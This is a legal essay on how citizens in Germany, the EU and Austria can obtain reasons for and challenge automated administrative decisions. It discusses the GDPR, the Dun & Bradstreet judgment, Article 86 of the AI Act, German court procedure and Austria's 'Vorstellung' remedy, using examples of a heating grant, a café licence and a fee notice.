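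He had both companies and the state in mind. His examples include a social network that sorts its users into personality types and a plan by the Austrian state to score unemployed people and use the scores to decide who gets support. To keep the label from getting lost in a privacy notice, he proposed compulsory symbols, which the GDPR leaves optional. He also considered a traffic-light rating similar to those for restaurant hygiene.

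From a label of this kind, the pensioner would learn that a model assessed him, but not why he scored 22 percent. Martini likewise argues that people understand a result only when they learn why the system decided their own case as it did. He read the GDPR as containing no general duty to give such reasons. Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, but he took this to cover only people who had already put forward their own point of view.

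Martini recommended a statutory duty to give reasons, both for fully automated decisions and for those in which software assists a human. The proposal is aimed at companies, since authorities already had this duty under § 39 VwVfG, whereas a private business normally does not have to explain why it turns a customer away. Martini wanted to keep that freedom as a general rule, but he justified an exception on the grounds that algorithms detect correlations, not causes, and sometimes make mistakes that would surprise a human. The duty would apply where these risks materialise and the decision has sensitive effects on fundamental rights.

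After a decision, existing law also entitled people to a free copy of their personal data under Article 15 GDPR. The pensioner could use it to check his payment record. Martini thought this right covered the data that went into the system more fully than the conclusions that came out. He considered a further right, proposed by other scholars, to challenge unreliable conclusions. His example is a website that infers from slow mouse movements that a customer is dissatisfied, when the customer may be tired.

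In the end he rejected that right. He argued that nobody can demand that others see them in a particular way, and that a supervisory authority is better equipped than an individual to check whether a model's assumptions are valid. He also relied on the economic freedom of whoever uses the software. This argument applies to a company's opinion of its customers, but not to the heating grant. The city has no such freedom to misjudge who is at serious risk, because this is a statutory condition and a court can fully review how the city applies it.

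### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU went further than Martini's reading of the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated the customer's creditworthiness. The customer wanted to know how the rating was produced.

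The Court derived a right to an explanation from Article 15(1)(h) GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

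This comes close to the letter that names the main factors. The case concerned a private company, but Article 15 binds authorities too, so the pensioner could rely on it against the city. However, he has to request the explanation, and the city has a month to answer, which it can extend by two more in complex cases. The deadline for challenging an administrative act is normally one month, so the explanation may arrive too late, whereas reasons under § 39 come with the refusal itself.

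### Secrecy, gaming and models that nobody understands

Software companies object that explanations expose trade secrets. Martini accepted this as a limit, especially for source code, unless safeguards exist, such as a confidential examination by a public authority. The Court has since ruled that companies cannot issue a blanket refusal. A company that invokes a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

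The city has a weaker argument for secrecy than a credit agency does. The exceptions in § 39(2) do not cover a supplier's trade secrets, and two sentences about a payment record reveal very little about a program. If the supplier forbids the city to name even the main factors, the city should have negotiated a different contract.

A more serious objection is that people will change their behaviour to get a better result from the model. Once applicants learn that punctual payment counts against them, some may leave a bill unpaid next autumn. For a similar reason, the Fiscal Code prohibits publishing details of the tax offices' risk management systems if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. But the heating model makes the decision itself, whereas those systems mainly select cases for closer checking, and a taxpayer who triggers a check still receives a decision with reasons.

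The city can reduce the danger by withholding exact weights and thresholds and by relying on facts it can verify, but it cannot remove it entirely, because refused applicants will talk to their neighbours. Part of the problem here, though, is the model itself, since rewarding people for not paying their bills is a bad rule even if it stays secret.

The technical objection is that nobody may be able to give a true explanation. Hoeren and Niehoff, in *KI und Datenschutz* (2018), point out that even the operators of a deep-learning system may not understand how it reaches its results. German lawyers were then debating whether people could demand the algorithm's formula or only its general principle. Hoeren and Niehoff propose disclosing the core criteria of the decision. In 2019 Martini still considered it extraordinarily difficult to obtain reasons from machine learning.

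How much this matters depends on the model. If the city adds up points for four or five factors, it can calculate exactly what each contributed. With a large neural network, it can change one input at a time and see when the result changes, but this tests the model's behaviour and may miss how several inputs work together. A human official has to state grounds that support the decision, and the authority has to defend them, even though officials do not always know their own motives, as defenders of such systems can fairly point out. If the city cannot do the same for its model, it should not use the model to refuse applications, because the city chose the technology and the pensioner should not be disadvantaged by its opacity.

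### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a further right to an explanation. It applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The city's model for the heating grant probably belongs there if it counts as an AI system.

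The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not depend on a solely automated decision, unlike the one under Article 15(1)(h) GDPR. It would also help the pensioner if an official had considered the score before refusing the grant. To that extent, the legislature has closed the gap that Martini criticised in 2019. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will matter most for partly automated decisions.

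It is less clear when people can use Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems in Annex III.

Article 86 belongs to the Act's provisions on remedies, not to the duties for high-risk systems. Since Annex III also already exists, a citizen can argue that the right has applied since August. An authority can reply that the right presupposes a high-risk system, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. This reply is plausible, because without those rules nobody can be certain which systems the right covers. But the city does not need a technical standard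 to tell the pensioner what role its model played.

The Act as adopted in 2024 gave authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless their design changed significantly. If the city introduced its model in 2025 and has not significantly changed its design since, the pensioner may have to wait until August 2030 to use Article 86. His right to reasons under § 39 does not depend on any of these dates.

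## How a decision made by software can be challenged

The reasons given for a decision help a citizen only if somebody can overturn it. Under Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, anyone whose rights a public authority violates can go to court. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a guarantee of effective protection, so judges must in principle examine the facts and the law themselves rather than simply adopt the authority's findings. This also applies when a program issued the notice.

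### From the notice to the court

The recipient usually starts by filing an objection (Widerspruch) with the authority within a month, and does not have to give reasons. The authority then checks whether its decision was lawful and, where it has discretion, whether it was sensible. If the decision was fully automated, this may be the first time an official reads the case. But several states have abolished the objection for many types of decision, and in those cases the first person to read the case may be a judge.

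The recipient can then sue in the administrative court, again within a month. Tax disputes go to the finance courts and most disputes over social benefits go to the social courts, under similar rules. If the notice does not explain these remedies correctly, the recipient has a year to use them instead of a month.

An objection or court action normally suspends the decision, but § 80(2) of the Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung (VwGO), the code of procedure for the administrative courts, makes an exception for public charges. Anyone who disputes a fee therefore has to pay it first, unless the authority or the court grants a suspension.

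### What the judges examine

A court reviews a bound decision in full. It establishes the facts, applies the statute and compares its result with the authority's. Where the authority has discretion, § 114 VwGO limits the court to checking for errors, such as a wrong factual basis, an irrelevant consideration or the authority's failure to recognise that it had a choice. The court therefore needs to know how the authority reached its decision.

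Suppose the café owner who wants tables on the pavement has also applied for a licence to serve alcohol, which the town must grant unless the owner is unreliable. The town's program, which only advises officials, predicts how likely a business is to cause trouble and gives the café 81 points out of 100. An official refuses both applications and cites the score.

The licence is a bound decision, so the town must grant it if the legal conditions are met. "Unreliable" is a vague term, but it leaves the town no margin of assessment, so the court decides for itself whether the applicant is unreliable. The judges will ask about unpaid taxes, convictions and earlier breaches of the rules. If they find none, they can order the town to grant the licence without knowing how the program works, because a score of 81 is not a ground for refusal under the statute.

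This becomes harder if the authority has no evidence except the score. The judges must then either find out how reliable the score is, probably with an expert's help, or disregard it. Disregarding it helps the café owner, since the town has to prove that the owner is unreliable. It would not help the pensioner from the heating grant example, because people who claim a benefit generally bear the risk that its conditions remain unproven. A court may therefore have to examine the software even when the decision is bound.

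For the tables, the official's reasoning matters from the start. If the official merely applied a cut-off score, the refusal is unlawful, as it would be for the parking permits. If the official also considered the width of the pavement and the neighbours' sleep, the refusal is easier to defend. But if, say, half the complaints behind the score concerned a bar that used to occupy the premises, the refusal would rest on incorrect facts, and the court could discover this only by learning which complaints the program counted.

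Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite Martini's warning that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept an algorithm's recommendation uncritically. This tendency, known as automation bias, is difficult to prove in court. § 114 VwGO allows the authority to add to its considerations during the trial, though not to exercise its discretion for the first time. A town's lawyers could therefore present a careful weighing of interests that the official never carried out. Judges should give more weight to what the official recorded before the dispute began.

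Even a café owner who wins in court will usually get only a new decision on the tables, because the court cannot exercise the town's discretion. The town may refuse again for better reasons.

The ban on automating discretion thus keeps most fully automated acts in the area where judicial review is strongest. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the scholar E. Buoso's reading that the legislature wanted to confine § 35a VwVfG to matters that computers can manage easily and courts can review in full. The harder cases for a court are often those in which an official has signed the decision.

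Kolain's own view of court control is undocumented, even though his project with Martini and Nink dealt with the control of algorithms.

### A faulty fee notice

Suppose a town charges property owners 4.50 euros a year per metre of land along the street for street cleaning. A woman owns a corner plot with 18 metres on the street, so she should pay 81 euros. After an update, the town's billing program also counts the 22 metres along a footpath, which the town's bylaw does not include. It sends her a notice for 180 euros.

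She can base her challenge on the fact that her plot has only 18 metres on the street, without alleging a software error. Under § 82 VwGO, her claim must identify the parties and the decision she is challenging, and should include the facts and evidence she relies on. She must also assert that the notice may violate her own rights, which is easy because the town has ordered her to pay.

The court must then investigate the facts itself under § 86 VwGO and is not limited to what the parties submit. It can request the land register map, read the bylaw and ask the town how it arrived at 40 metres. But the Federal Administrative Court has warned judges against searching for errors unprompted in disputes over municipal charges. A claimant who writes only that the fee seems high may therefore get a less thorough review than one who mentions the 18 metres.

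Once the court knows the length and the rate, it does not need the source code. Under § 113(2) VwGO it can set the fee at 81 euros itself, or tell the town how to recalculate it if the calculation is laborious. The judgment does not change the fees of other corner-plot owners who have missed the deadline. The town may correct their notices, but the owners generally cannot force it to.

If the calculation is less transparent, the files become more important. Under § 99 VwGO, the town must submit its files and electronic documents and give the court information. Under § 100, the claimant may inspect whatever the court receives. This can include a record of the update or the data the program used, but a municipal file will rarely contain the source code, which the supplier may hold.

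The highest supervisory authority may withhold material if disclosure would harm the federation or a state, or if the material is secret by law or by its nature. A supplier's trade secrets can qualify. If a party contests the refusal, a specialised panel at a higher court examines the material in closed proceedings and decides whether the refusal was lawful. If it was, the trial court must decide the case without the material. Withholding it would hardly matter for the street-cleaning fee, and the town bears the risk anyway if it cannot show that the conditions for the charge are met.

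### Errors that do not count

The notice may also have procedural faults. It may, for example, have breached the duty to give reasons by stating only the total and not the number of metres. Under § 45 VwVfG, the town has until the end of the last court proceedings that examine the facts to supply missing reasons or hold a missing hearing, and the error then no longer counts. For many municipal charges, state law refers to similar rules in the Fiscal Code.

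This weakens the duties considerably, since an authority can wait to see who sues. But if the missing reasons caused the woman to miss the deadline, § 45(3) treats the delay as not her fault. If her objection fails only because the town has since repaired the error, the town must reimburse her necessary costs. A late hearing must give the authority a real opportunity to reconsider, and the Federal Administrative Court does not accept an exchange of written submissions in court as a substitute. Running the same program again on the same data would hardly be enough either.

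Even an error that the town has not repaired may be harmless under § 46 VwVfG. This is more often the case for a bound decision than for one like the decision on the café's tables, where a different outcome was possible. The federal reform act of 3 July 2026, the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), changed neither § 45 nor § 46.

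### Speed cameras and raw data

A court can have a plot of land measured again, but some facts are known only from a machine's record. Suppose a sewage fee depends on water use, and a digital meter reports 210 cubic metres for a household that used about 110 in earlier years. An expert can test the meter but can't measure the past year's water use again.

German courts have dealt with this problem in disputes over speeding fines. In July 2019 the Saarland Constitutional Court overturned a speeding conviction based on a measurement from a Traffistar S 350 laser device. The device did not store the raw data from which it had calculated the speed. The court held that a driver must be able to have the measurement checked afterwards, even if the device has official approval. Without the data the driver could not mount an effective defence, so the trial court should not have used the result. The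 court based its judgment on Saarland's own constitution, and courts in several other states declined to follow it.

In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a driver who had asked for existing information that was not in the case file, including raw data (2 BvR 1616/18). The authority and the courts had refused the request. In such proceedings, courts rely on approved devices unless there are concrete signs of a fault. The Constitutional Court held that a driver who has to provide such signs must also be able to look for them. The right to a fair trial therefore includes, in principle, access to existing information outside the file. The driver must request it in time, and it must be connected with the alleged offence and recognisably relevant to the defence.

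The 2020 decision did not require authorities to store raw data. In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about a device that stored no data as inadmissible, because the complainant had not adequately shown that the constitution requires authorities to create such evidence.

The rulings do not apply directly to administrative acts, because a fine is a punishment and the right to a fair trial protects the accused against the state. In a fee dispute, the court investigates the facts itself under § 86 VwGO, and the authority has to prove what it charges for. But in practice, as with fines, judges are more likely to investigate when a claimant raises concrete doubts, so the argument for access applies well here too. If the meter's stored readings are not in the file, the household can ask the court to obtain them under § 99 VwGO.

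The argument for a duty to store data applies less well. For the corner plot, stored data would be convenient but unnecessary. For the water meter, the burden of proof can protect the household, because an authority that has deleted its only evidence may lose the case. An applicant for a benefit lacks this protection and would gain most from a statutory duty to keep the input data and the model version. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, authorities will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, but court cases often take longer.

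### A human on request

Some laws give people a simpler remedy than a lawsuit. Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 law on the use of information technology, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz, lets a person affected by an AI decision demand that a human review it, through an objection called the "KI-Rüge". The law is aimed at data-driven systems such as machine learning, so the woman with the corner plot would probably need the ordinary objection. Even where the KI-Rüge is available, filing an ordinary objection as well is safer, because a German administrative act normally remains effective until somebody withdraws or annuls it.

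Austria has chosen a rule with a stronger effect. The Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament, passed an amendment to the general law on administrative procedure (AVG) on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). The three governing parties voted for it, and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the upper house, approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

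The new rules take effect at the end of the day on which the law is published, according to the Austrian government's bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden* (Österreichisches Parlament). The reports on the parliamentary votes don't include a publication date, so it is uncertain whether the law was in force in early December 2026.

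The bill's § 57b gives the recipient of a fully automated decision two weeks to file a "Vorstellung", a written request to set it aside. The decision then lapses retroactively, even if it was lawful, and a human must make any new one. According to the Österreichisches Parlament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*), the recipient need not give reasons. The new decision can be challenged in the administrative court, which can examine every question of fact and law. The government could have relied on the existing court complaint to satisfy Article 22 GDPR, but that complaint requires reasons and does not entitle anyone to a new decision by the authority.

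The Vorstellung would suit the woman with the corner plot well. Her notice would have to state that it was fully automated, she could remove it with one sentence, and an official would then have to calculate the fee. The Vorstellung is riskier for someone who has received a partial grant, because the grant lapses along with the rest of the decision and § 57b does not rule out a less favourable new one.

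The most common criticism is that the law leaves it to citizens to protect themselves. Januschewsky (2026), in the consultant's blog post *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, calls the result a "Human on Request" instead of a human who checks each decision before it takes effect. Writing for the digital rights group epicenter.works, Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) made a similar point about an earlier draft in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*. They argued that two weeks is short when people often cannot recognise a program's errors, and that appeals are designed to correct individual cases, not to find systematic faults. *Beilage Offener Brief*, epicenter.works' annex to an open letter on the later bill, repeats the concern that errors can remain undiscovered.

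That earlier draft would also have let people object before the decision. According to the text published by the Österreichisches Parlament, applicants could have objected in the application, and others within a week of learning of the procedure. Kneidinger and Lohninger doubted that many people would use this right if it meant waiting longer. The June bill no longer contains the right.

Supporters reply that a human check of every case would remove the benefit of automation. Jochen Danninger, secretary general of the Austrian Economic Chamber, argued in APA-OTS's *WKÖ-Danninger* (2026) that automated decisions could speed up procedures. The law is aimed mainly at simple, standardised mass procedures. Its explanatory notes claim that more effective protection is hardly possible if automation is to save any work. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, had no objection in principle to the Vorstellung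 in the earlier draft.

The reply is convincing for decisions that recipients can check themselves. If a town sends out 10,000 fee notices and 200 are wrong, it makes sense for officials to deal with the people who complain, provided each notice shows the metres and the rate. The reply is much less convincing for decisions made by a statistical model. The pensioner can file a Vorstellung without a legal argument, but he needs some reason to suspect that the refusal is wrong. People who trust official letters or read them late will not file one.

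The authority must therefore look for errors too. The bill requires a documented test phase before a system is used and continuing checks afterwards, which the explanatory notes describe as random checks by officials. A new § 68(2a) would let the authority cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, while protecting acquired rights as far as possible. In the Bundesrat, the Green member Elisabeth Kittl objected that this leaves people unsure whether they can rely on a decision. Existing law already allows changes in the recipient's favour at any time. An Austrian town that discovered the footpath error through one complaint could therefore correct the notices for all the other corner plots, but § 68 would not oblige it to.
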